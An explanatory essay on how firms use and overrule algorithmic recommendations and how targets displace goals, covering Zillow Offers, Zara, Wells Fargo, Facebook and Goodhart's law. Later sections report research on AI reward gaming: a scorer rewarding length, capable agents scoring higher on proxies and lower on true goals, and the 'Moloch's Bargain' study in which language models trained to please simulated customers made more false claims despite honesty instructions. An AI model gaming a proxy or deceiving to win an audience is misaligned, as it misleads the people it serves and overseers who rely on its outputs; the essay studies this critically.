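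Hortaçsu and colleagues then simulated the prices the airline would charge if one rational decision-maker set them all. They found that total welfare, the combined gains to customers and the airline, would be lower than under the existing arrangement. So if the airline earned more from the change, its customers would lose more than it gained. The earlier draft estimated that leisure travellers would pay less and business travellers significantly more. The simulation covers one company and depends on the demand estimates, but it is a good reason not to assume that customers benefit when a firm's pricing system works better.

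The published version also interprets the airline's behaviour more generously than the draft did. It argues that the prices make sense given which department controls which input. That is, each department may be managing its own inputs reasonably, even though no single decision-maker would have chosen the resulting prices.

### Zillow Offers

An airline risks only a few hundred dollars on each seat, but Zillow used similar methods to buy houses. Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States, and it had published automated estimates of home values, called Zestimates, since 2006. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which made cash offers to homeowners, renovated the houses it bought and resold them. Opendoor, its largest competitor, had been doing this since 2014.

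Zillow's models had to predict what a house would sell for three to six months later. Zillow (2021) told investors that it had aimed to keep its average result within 2 percentage points of breaking even, which left little room for error. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65 percent for homes listed for sale and 7.26 percent for other homes. The second figure is probably the better guide, because many people who ask for a cash offer have not listed their home. Zillow Offers did not rely on the Zestimate alone, since its offers originally came from an algorithm and from specialist pricing analysts, according to a 2024 court ruling that Zillow (2026) included with its petition to the Supreme Court.

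Zillow also had a target of buying 5,000 houses a month, which its chief executive, Rich Barton, wanted to reach because a larger business could spread its costs over more sales. In early 2021 house prices rose faster than the models had predicted, so Zillow's offers were too low and few owners accepted. It bought only 1,856 homes in the first quarter.

The fullest account of what happened next comes from investors who sued Zillow. Their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, alleges that a senior executive called the shortfall a "code red". Managers then began "Project Ketchup", which added as much as 7 percent to the prices the algorithm and analysts had chosen. Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. Some employees warned that it was paying too much. The complaint also alleges that Zillow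 ordered less renovation work and paid lower rates for it, and that contractors responded by refusing jobs.

Zillow's unsold houses piled up in the third quarter, when it sold only 3,032 homes, less than a third of the number it bought (Michigan Public, 2021). On 18 October it stopped signing new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year, citing a lack of capacity for renovations. On 2 November the board decided to close Zillow Offers, and the company said it would cut about a quarter of its workforce.

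Zillow (2021) announced that it had reduced the stated value of its houses by $304 million in the third quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth. This forecast was too pessimistic. The reduction for the whole year was $407.9 million, according to Zillow's annual report. Barton told investors in February 2022 that homes were selling faster and at better prices than the company had projected, RISMedia reported. The division that included Zillow Offers still lost $881 million before tax in 2021, on revenue of $6 billion, after losing $320 million in 2020. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) put the average loss at about $25,000 for each home sold, before interest.

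### Why Zillow lost money

Something must have pushed thousands of offers too high at once, because random errors in valuing individual houses can't explain the loss. If those errors were independent and had a standard deviation of 10 percent, overpayments on some houses would offset underpayments on others, and the average error across 9,680 homes would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percent.

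Barton blamed the difficulty of forecasting the market. On the investor call, Zillow said that its average result had swung from a gain of 5.76 percent in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5 to 7 percent in the fourth. The gain supports his explanation, because it was already far outside the 2 percent target and Zillow had probably bought many of the homes it sold that spring before Project Ketchup began. When an analyst pointed out that house prices were still rising, Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, replied that they were rising much more slowly than before. Zillow was losing money because it had bought homes at prices that assumed a faster rise.

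The investors blamed managers who wanted to buy more houses. The alleged additions to offers, of up to 7 percent, are about as large as the loss Zillow expected on each home in the fourth quarter. Purchases rose fivefold between the first quarter and the third. Parker's remarks on the call partly support the investors' allegation. He said the company had decided to grow after its first-quarter performance, at a time when its models were not keeping up with prices. Adding to the offers may have been sensible in the spring, when the models' estimates were too low, but it became dangerous when price growth slowed.

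Sellers may also have known more than Zillow did. An owner knows about the damp in the basement and can compare several offers, so owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, a problem economists call adverse selection. Only about 10 percent of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer accepted one. Suppose offers equal a home's true value on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percent. If one owner in ten accepts, and owners decide only by how generous the offer is, the accepted offers will be 8.8 percent too high on average. If owners accept only because they need to move quickly, the accepted offers will be no higher than the rest. The actual effect was presumably between these two cases, but Zillow's filings do not show where.

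Zillow faced adverse selection even when it was making money on each house, and it could have lowered every offer to allow for it, so adverse selection alone does not explain the swing. But selection does make errors about the market more expensive. More owners accept when offers run ahead of market prices than when offers lag behind rising prices, so the company buys the most houses when it is overpaying.

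I think the pressure for volume explains most of the size of the loss, since Zillow expanded its purchases quickly while its finance chief knew the forecasts were lagging. Forecast error better explains why it closed the business instead of only ending Project Ketchup. Barton said Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets. But when the company put the errors it had seen into its financial model, the business needed too much capital to be safe at ten or twenty times its current size. Opendoor's record suggests he was right to worry. It stayed in the business and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates rose and the housing market slowed.

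Zillow argued in court that it had disclosed the "inherent pricing risks" of the business "from day one", according to Law360. On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal against the class action (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*). Three weeks later, the company agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If the court approves the settlement, the allegations about Project Ketchup will never go to trial.

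## How people use and overrule a system's recommendations

Zillow's managers could overrule its pricing system, and the investors allege in their complaint that managers did so on a large scale. Most firms keep some human check between a recommendation and a decision. The person may have information the system lacks, such as a rival's plan to close a shop, and may catch an absurd result before customers see it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes a software mistake that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost small sellers up to £100,000.

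Human review of a system's recommendations can fail because the reviewer rejects too many or accepts too many. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it outperforms the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described it in 2015 in people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake. Later research found that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can adjust its answer slightly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it properly, even when it is wrong.

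A firm cannot tell from the override rate alone whether its staff are right to overrule a system. At one consumer electronics company, staff were still overriding an inventory system more than 80 percent of the time after a year, and they may have been either stubborn or right. To find out, a firm has to cancel some overrides at random, let the others stand and compare the results.

### Car parts: when buyers knew more than the software

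*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software used car registrations, weather and past sales to forecast demand for each part in each store, and flagged parts that were no longer worth stocking. Buyers could keep a flagged part in stock, and did so more than half the time. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

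The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent on average, but raised it by more than 23 percent on products that were new to the market and still growing. The average was negative because most car parts are mature or in decline.

A new part has no sales history for the software to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts from a dealer, who buys them from manufacturers such as Bosch. Those manufacturers learn which new parts are selling before an independent retailer does, and the researchers' interviews suggested that they often tell buyers. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the pattern, since a supplier can add little to ten years of sales data on a brake pad.

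The 5.77 percent therefore depends heavily on the mix of products. A fashion retailer, which replaces most of its range every season, might see the opposite average effect, even with equally skilled buyers. The car-parts retailer could probably have done better than either arrangement by letting buyers overrule the software only on new products.

### Zara: when managers pursued a different goal

Zara, the Spanish clothing retailer, introduced software to recommend prices for its clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software increased clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. The company then offered it to managers elsewhere but let them make the final decision. In the autumn and winter campaign of 2010, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0 percent of the recommendations, while managers of franchises followed 46.4 percent.

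Most of the overrides were price cuts, often where the software had recommended leaving the price alone. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca trace this to managers' earlier rule of thumb, which was to cut the price of anything that would not sell out by the end of the sale. The managers' weekly reports showed the share of stock sold in a column labelled "success", and they usually aimed for at least 90 percent.

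Suppose a shop has 100 coats left. At £40 it would sell 70 of them and take £2,800, and at £25 it would sell all 100 and take £2,500. The higher price earns £300 more, but the report, which measures success by the share of stock sold, shows 70 percent instead of 100. Zara already tied its managers' pay to revenue, which gave them a reason to choose the higher price, but they had spent years watching the share of stock sold.

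The number of prices to set also affected how often managers overruled the system, but the effect differed between Zara's own stores and its franchises. When a product group had one more price to set, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendations, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely, though the second figure is only weakly significant. One explanation the researchers offer is that the managers for Zara's own stores worked together at headquarters and felt they had to prove themselves, whereas franchise managers could leave a heavy workload to the software without colleagues watching.

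Zara tried to persuade managers to follow the software's recommendations by changing what they saw on the screen. In 2011 it began to display the revenue measure that the software was maximizing, with no detectable effect. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week a year earlier, and franchise managers' use of the recommendations rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with managers of Zara's own stores. The rise was largest among those who had followed the fewest recommendations, though unusually low rates also tend to move back towards the average without any intervention.

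The study measures how often managers agreed with the software, not how much each override earned, so the evidence that overrides cost money is indirect. It comes from the pilot and from the fact that managers kept returning to a rule that was not designed to maximize revenue.

### Hotels: the cost of a slow check

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies nine hotels where the managers' main problem was finding time to set prices. The data cover about 14 months, with almost 6 million daily observations of room prices and recommendations. Most of the hotels are family businesses with about 50 rooms, and their managers spend little of the week on pricing. An outside company's software updated its recommendation for a room about once a week, but the manager changed the price about once a month.

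Managers could accept a recommendation with one click, but to choose a different price they had to open another screen and type it in. Across all the data, about two-thirds of price changes copied the recommendation exactly. Among rooms whose last price had matched the recommendation, the share was 84 percent, rising to 95 percent when the recommendation had moved by at least 10 percent. Managers were therefore most likely to copy the recommendation when it had changed a lot, which is when a mistake would cost the most.

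Garcia and colleagues explain this with a model in which attention takes effort. The loss from a wrong price is $\eta(p-p^*)^2$, where $p$ is the price, $p^*$ is the best price and $\eta$ is a constant. A room that is €2 too cheap costs the hotel $4\eta$ and one that is €10 too cheap costs it $100\eta$, so a busy manager ignores small gaps and reacts to large ones. When she acts, she can click to accept the system's recommendation or spend more time working out her own price.

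Changing prices takes the software company no effort, so it wants more frequent changes than the manager does and has a reason to exaggerate. In the estimated model, it inflates its recommended changes by a factor of 1.2, so when its information points to a €10 increase, it recommends €12. A manager who simply clicks to accept gets the inflated price. Managers in the model expect the exaggeration and discount the advice. If the company stopped exaggerating, they would go on discounting and respond too little, so the exaggeration persists.

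The researchers did not have access to the pricing algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from managers' behavior. When the algorithm recommended a 10 percent change and managers typed in their own prices instead, they changed the price by about 7 percent. Managers who distrusted the software for some other reason could have produced the same pattern.

According to the model, the managers' pricing reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1 to 2 percent compared with never changing prices. Letting the software set prices would have reduced those losses by 4 to 36 percent, depending on the hotel. About 80 percent of the gain would come from changing prices more often. These results come from simulations, and no hotel tried handing over the decision. But they suggest that the human check was expensive here mostly because recommended prices didn't take effect until the manager logged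 in. Some rental-pricing software can accept recommendations automatically, which removes the delay but also much of the human check.

### AI advice on strategy

A price recommendation is a single number that a manager can compare with another, but advice about what business to pursue is usually a list of suggestions, and the recipient has to decide which ones suit the firm.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested such advice on 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés. The researchers gave a random half of the owners an adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners received a business training guide, a form of help that earlier studies had found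 to have almost no effect. The researchers then surveyed all the owners about their revenue and profit four times over two months.

On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses had been doing better or worse than the median. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser made the weaker businesses do nearly 10 percent worse and may have made the stronger ones do over 15 percent better. The loss is more certain than the gain; in the working paper, the confidence interval for the stronger businesses' gain just included zero.

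Owners of stronger and weaker businesses asked similar questions and received similar advice, so Otis and colleagues looked at what they did with it. The average owner received about 24 suggestions. Among weaker businesses, about 51 percent of owners with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, compared with 39 percent of those without it. Owners of stronger businesses more often described changes particular to their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts.

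*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the generic moves often eroded margins and raised costs without bringing in enough new business. That is plausible, but the trial randomized who had access to the adviser, not which suggestions they followed. The weaker owners may have carried out good ideas badly, or lacked the money to try the better ones.

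Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, obtained a more favourable result with a different method. They took ten business plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a European start-up accelerator, which offers new firms money and mentoring. They gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, each entrepreneur's description of the problem and asked it to write the rest of the plan. They also used a language model to correct the spelling and grammar in the entrepreneurs' versions, so that errors would not decide the outcome. Then 250 people with investment experience rated the plans without knowing who had written them.

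The evaluators recommended accepting 57 percent of the human plans and about 62 percent of the AI plans. The AI's advantage came from the five plans that the accelerator had rejected. For the five it had accepted, the AI versions scored about the same as the originals.

In the accelerator experiment, the AI helped most where the human plan was weak, while in Kenya the weaker businesses lost money. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Nobody in the accelerator experiment had to choose between suggestions or carry out a plan, and a convincing plan can still fail when customers and rivals respond to it. The AI in that experiment also started from a problem that a human had already identified.

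The same researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 could judge plans, using 138 entries to a start-up competition. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the average scores of the investors who judged the entries. Agreement between individual investors was only 0.25, and about four of them scored each plan. If their errors were independent, two separate panels of four would agree at about 0.57, so GPT-3.5 agreed with the panel nearly as well as a second panel would have. But the correlation only measures agreement with investors, who are often wrong about which companies will succeed.

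Both studies used models that are now well out of date. A current model would probably write better plans than GPT-3.5 did. The effect on the Kenyan result is harder to predict. A better model might ask more about the business and make fewer poor suggestions, but an owner would still have to judge whether people in her neighbourhood would buy more at a lower price.

### What a reviewer needs to know

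A reviewer can improve a recommendation even if her own estimates are less accurate than the system's. Suppose the clothing chain's software estimates the best price for a coat with a typical error of £5, and the manager's own estimate has a typical error of £10. If the errors are independent, the best combination puts 80 percent of the weight on the software's price and 20 percent on hers, which reduces the typical error to about £4.50. If the software recommends £58 and she thinks £68, she should charge £60. If she charges £68 instead, the typical error is £10, twice that of the software's price.

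The improvement disappears if her estimate comes from the same sales report that the software used, because she would then count the same evidence twice. She therefore needs information that the software lacked, and she needs to know what information it already used. She also needs to know what it is set to maximize, or she will "correct" prices that were right for the firm's goal, as Zara's managers did.

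It also helps if a reviewer learns how her past overrides turned out. Many firms never collect this information, and a reviewer who is blamed for bad overrides but not for bad acceptances will learn to accept the system's recommendations. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) shows how a firm can measure the quality of overrides. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando, the online fashion retailer where they ran the experiments. Zalando's software sets discounts by default, and managers who specialize in a category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can propose larger ones. These managers know the trends but propose the same discount in every country, while the software sets a separate one for each. Other managers then approve the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only whether the overall level of discounts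 is acceptable.

Before the experiments, the researchers used the company's forecasts to rank overrides by their predicted effect on the profit margin. For 15 days, they blocked a random selection of overrides from the worse half, without telling the managers who had proposed them. Profit on those items rose by 237 percent, probably from a very low base, although revenue fell by 60 percent. In a larger experiment with about 650,000 products, they blocked overrides regardless of their predicted effect for 13 days and found no significant effect on profit. Blocking overrides from the better half reduced profit.

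Zalando could therefore predict which overrides to keep, even though the people proposing them could not reliably tell. But the experiments lasted only two weeks, which was too short to show whether clothes left unsold because the company blocked a discount would need a bigger one at the end of the season.

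## How a target replaces the goal it was meant to serve

Zara's managers kept cutting clearance prices because their weekly reports counted the share of stock sold, which was only a rough guide to revenue. Many measures mislead in this way once people or programs work to raise them. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, adds that the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have noticed the problem before Goodhart.

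### Four ways a proxy can fail

A proxy can fail without anyone cheating. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of failure by what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error. Suppose the clothing chain ranks possible sites by forecast profit. True profits average £200,000 a year with a standard deviation of £100,000, and the forecast errors have the same standard deviation. A site with a forecast of £500,000 will earn only £350,000 on average, because half the variation in the forecasts is error. The chain should still choose that site but expect less than the forecast. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this form seems the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction.

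That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors follow a normal distribution. But if very large errors are more common than very large true values, the options with the highest scores can be worse than those slightly below them. For example, if one forecast in a thousand is ten times too high because someone mistyped the rent, and software searches ten thousand sites, the sites it ranks highest will mostly be those with mistyped rents.

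Extremal Goodhart occurs when a system optimizes beyond the range in which the firm observed the relationship. The chain's coat earns £700 a week at a price of £30 and £1,200 at £40. A model that draws a straight line through those two points predicts £4,200 a week at £100, but nobody buys the coat at that price.

In causal Goodhart, the firm raises the proxy directly without advancing the goal. Customers with a loyalty card may spend twice as much as others, so a retail chain sets each shop a target for issuing cards. Staff then sign up everyone who reaches the till, but spending hardly changes, because the original cardholders spent more only because they already liked the shop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example for language models. If good answers tend to be longer, a model that scores answers may learn to reward length, and selecting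 for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with their own goals. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) repeats an example from the economics of pay. A garage rewards mechanics for completed repairs, so they mislead customers about what their cars need, and the number of repairs goes up.

These forms often occur together, and all of them matter more when the optimizer is stronger. Kolt cites 2022 work by Pan and colleagues, who found that more capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true goal.

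### When a weak bonus beats a strong one

Economists formally modeled a related problem long before anyone applied the model to AI. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer can measure output well. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, and that a bonus for one draws effort away from the others. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, they may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

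A shop assistant at the clothing chain might divide her day between selling, which the till records, and looking after customers, which nothing records. Let $B_s$ be the value to the chain of one more hour of selling, and $B_c$ the value of one more hour of care. When a bonus induces her to sell for an extra hour, $k$ hours of that come out of care. If she does not mind risk, the best bonus for an hour's worth of selling is

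$$\text{bonus} = B_s - k\,B_c.$$

With $B_s$ at £30 and $B_c$ at £40, the best bonus is £30 if selling takes no time from care, £10 if $k$ is 0.5, and zero if $k$ is 0.75. It falls further if sales are a noisy measure of her effort and she dislikes an uncertain income.

For their starkest result, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker has two tasks, only one of which is measured, that she doesn't mind which she does, and that the firm gets no value if she neglects the unmeasured one. Even the smallest bonus then draws all her effort to the measured task. They also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, so under a fixed wage she is willing to divide her time as the manager asks. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if she responds strongly to incentives.

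Pay in fast-food chains fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees of firms such as McDonald's paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it. A salaried manager with an equally strong incentive to raise this month's sales might neglect that value. The theory can explain this pattern, but the pattern is not a test of the theory, and franchisees may differ from managers in other ways.

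The model also supports putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. Firms do something similar when they let software set prices and leave service to staff. But this works only if the tasks can be separated, and prices can affect service. For example, a clearance price that fills the shop with bargain hunters makes good service harder.

### Objectives that leave something out

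Software uses limited resources, such as shelf space, money or room on a screen. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a program's objective omits some of the things people value. In the paper's model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The program's objective covers only $J$ of them, where $J<L$. Because resources are limited, the program eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another.

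If the program settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the program could reduce it, use the freed resources on an attribute in its objective, and get a higher score.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which this is disastrous. However low a level of welfare one picks, fully optimizing a fixed incomplete objective will end at or below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, whichever attributes the objective includes. The theorem assumes that trade-offs between attributes eventually stop being worthwhile, as happens with diminishing returns. Formally, the set of feasible states with welfare at or above any given level must be closed and bounded.

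Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a social-media feed. Its designers value advertising income ($a$), the quality of interactions ($b$), variety ($c$) and the community's well-being ($d$). The total value is $a+b+c+d$, and users' limited attention requires that $a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2\le 100$. The objective includes only $a$ and $b$, which are easier to measure. Here is one path the feed could take from a starting point with plenty of variety and well-being:

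| Stage | $a$ and $b$, each | $c$ and $d$, each | Program's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimized | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimized | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but the total value peaks at 20 and then falls below where it started. A company that evaluated the program at the middle stage would conclude, correctly up to that point, that the objective was working well.

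The theorem describes a program that can freely trade one attribute for another and keeps optimizing the same objective. Most business software has much less freedom. A program that only sets coat prices can damage staff morale or the chain's reputation only through those prices. The theorem's assumptions become more realistic as a firm gives one agent control of prices, stock, hiring and advertising.

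### What contracts leave unsaid

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that objectives for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Designers, like the parties to a contract, cannot foresee everything, and covering more cases takes time and money. Parties leave out terms that no court could verify, and designers leave out goals that no known method can teach a program to pursue. Both may also leave gaps on purpose, to fill when they know more.

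Contracts mostly work because human agents don't rely on the text alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a worker who both receive a reward for each box they carry across a room. When a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over because its objective doesn't cover vases. The worker's contract doesn't cover vases either, but she walks around it because law and custom have in effect added a term to her contract. She knows that a court might make her pay for the damage, that her employer might dismiss her and tell others why, and that she would feel ashamed.

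A general rule such as "change as little as possible" cannot replace this knowledge. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured patients, the vase hardly matters, unless the patients regard it as sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can work out what the surrounding community expects, instead of systems with one community's values built in.

In 2018, this was a distant research goal. Language models have since learned a great deal about human norms from their training text, and a current model would very probably infer that it should avoid the vase. An agent told only to maximize a bank balance, as in some experiments with AI-run businesses, depends heavily on this ability. But further training on a business target can weaken its tendency to follow the norms it has learned.

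### Wells Fargo's sales goals

A strong enough target can also lead people to violate norms they know, even when they face real penalties for it. Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, based its retail business on "cross-selling", or selling more products to existing customers. A customer who chooses to hold several accounts at one bank is probably satisfied with it, so the number of products per household seemed a good sign of a healthy relationship. The bank's well-known target was eight products per household.

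In 2010, a Wells Fargo branch employee told senior executives that staff who missed their sales goals would lose their jobs, according to The Nation Thailand's *Wells Fargo reaches $3 billion settlement with DOJ, SEC over fake-accounts scandal*. In the settlement, announced in 2020 in the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, the bank admitted that thousands of employees had provided millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without the customer's consent. They had forged signatures, created PINs for debit cards that nobody had requested, and moved customers' money into the new accounts, a practice known inside the bank as "simulated funding". Some had changed customers' contact details to keep the customers from finding out and to prevent the bank from reaching them for satisfaction surveys.

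The scandal became public in September 2016, when the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle regulators' investigations. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* put the number of unauthorized accounts at up to 2.1 million. The bank raised its estimate to about 3.5 million in 2017, after examining a longer period. From 2018 until June 2025, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The $3 billion settlement was in addition to these penalties.

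Employees had a reason to cheat because a fake account counted toward the sales goals as much as a real one, but that does not explain why the cheating continued for 14 years. The Department of Justice says that top managers in the retail division knew about it as early as 2002, and knew that pressure to meet the goals was making it worse. An internal investigator called it a "growing plague" in 2004. Senior managers questioned the strategy, but the division's leaders refused to change it and told the board that the problem was individual misconduct.

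Wells Fargo dismissed more than 5,300 employees over sales practices between 2011 and 2015. Their replacements had to meet the same kind of goals. The board has said it did not know this number until regulators announced the 2016 penalty, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. The independent directors then commissioned an investigation, which involved 100 interviews and searches of more than 35 million documents (Wells Fargo, *Sales Practices Investigation Report*, 2017). Wells Fargo (2017) put its total pay penalties for executives at more than $180 million, including a further $47 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the division.

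### Facebook's ranking change

At Facebook, software pursued the target and managers decided whether to correct it. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially with friends and family, over videos and articles that people viewed passively. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, so the change was an attempt to replace a bad proxy with a better one.

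Software cannot detect whether an interaction is meaningful, so Facebook used a formula that gave points for interactions that could be counted. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on the formula in September 2021, using internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee. An early version gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a simple reshare, and thirty for a substantial comment, with adjustments for how close the people were. Before those adjustments, ten substantial comments in an argument between strangers could count as much as 300 likes.

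Facebook's researchers found that some publishers and political parties had shifted towards posts that provoked outrage, because these attracted comments and reshares, which the formula rewarded. This was adversarial Goodhart. Staff proposed giving less weight to posts that the software predicted would spread through long chains of reshares, and Facebook did this for political and health content. But according to an internal memo from 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to apply the change more widely if it would materially reduce the interactions measure.

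Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before social media existed. It also said that people will find ways to exploit any algorithm, and that it had a team working to limit the harm. In its first point, Facebook was answering a larger accusation than the documents support. They are evidence of which posts the formula rewarded, but not of how much it changed people's politics.

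### Language models trained to win customers

Facebook's software ranked posts that people had written, but a firm can also train a language model to write posts its audience prefers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how this training affects honesty, using two small open models, Qwen and Llama, with about 8 billion parameters each.

Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different biographies and chose between the pitches. The researchers then trained each pitch-writing model on the winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They repeated the experiment with election candidates' statements and with social-media posts about news stories. A stronger model, GPT-4o, compared the results with the source material and flagged false or misleading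 claims, which appeared even though the researchers had instructed the models to be truthful.

The table gives the results of the second version of the training. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model to the original one, so 50 percent means no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Output flagged as false or misleading, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
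| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The trained Llama was also more persuasive to people, who preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

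The headline figures make the effects sound larger than they are. El and Zou summarize the sales experiment as a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3 percent is actually a gain in win rate, and it comes from a different version of the training than the 14.0 percent. The rise in deceptive marketing is the change from 2.28 to 2.60 percent in the table, or about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. The largest effect is much harder to dismiss, since Qwen's false posts on social media nearly tripled.

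Other results suggest that the effect depends on the audience and the model. When the simulated audience had demographic profiles instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches still became more common, but false election claims did not increase on average. Llama's social-media posts became more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but won almost no extra customers, so chance or retraining itself may account for some of the changes.

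The simulated customers also had no way to check a claim. A real buyer who receives a plastic watch case can return it and leave a bad review, which would make lying less profitable. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Training a model to please an audience that cannot check its claims can make the model less truthful, even when its instructions require honesty.

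### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is to measure more of what matters. Manheim notes that when reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science and art don't count at all, so even a crude measure of them can help. In the feed example above, adding variety to the objective raises the final total value from 14.1 to 17.3, although well-being still falls to zero. Extra measures help much less if people can game all of them in the same way. Wells Fargo surveyed its customers, but employees altered the customers' contact details so that the surveys wouldn't reach them.

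A hard constraint can protect something that is difficult to weigh against profit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the program cannot change the omitted attributes, a suitable objective for the others will produce only real gains. But a constraint that is too strict prevents useful changes. In the feed example, requiring variety and well-being to stay at 7 would keep the total value at 16. A minimum of 5 would let the program reach 20, but the company would have to know that 5 was the right number.

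A constraint must also be enforceable. Software can reject any price above £55 before a customer sees it, whereas El and Zou's instruction to be truthful relied on the model to follow it. Limits on people can backfire. Manheim cites a warning that once regulators set a legal maximum on working hours, airlines began to schedule crews as close to it as possible.

Weaker optimization means stopping before the score reaches its maximum. If the feed's program stops when $a$ and $b$ are each 3, the total value is 18.8, which is below the best possible result but well above the 14.1 from full optimization. The firm gives up some profit, however, whenever the proxy was reliable after all. Manheim suggests paying salespeople for reaching a set level instead of rewarding every additional sale. The Wells Fargo case shows that this doesn't help if the level is unrealistic, and Zillow's target of 5,000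 houses a month was also a set level.

Periodically revising the objective is probably the most useful remedy, because the right objective changes as the program succeeds. At the start of the feed example, the company gains most from more income and better interactions, so an objective that includes only those two works well. Once all four attributes reach 5, the company should stop the program or change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a series of such revisions can keep improving the outcome, provided that the program doesn't waste resources and makes only small changes between reviews. Software that reprices every hour needs more frequent reviews than a sales plan that changes once a year.

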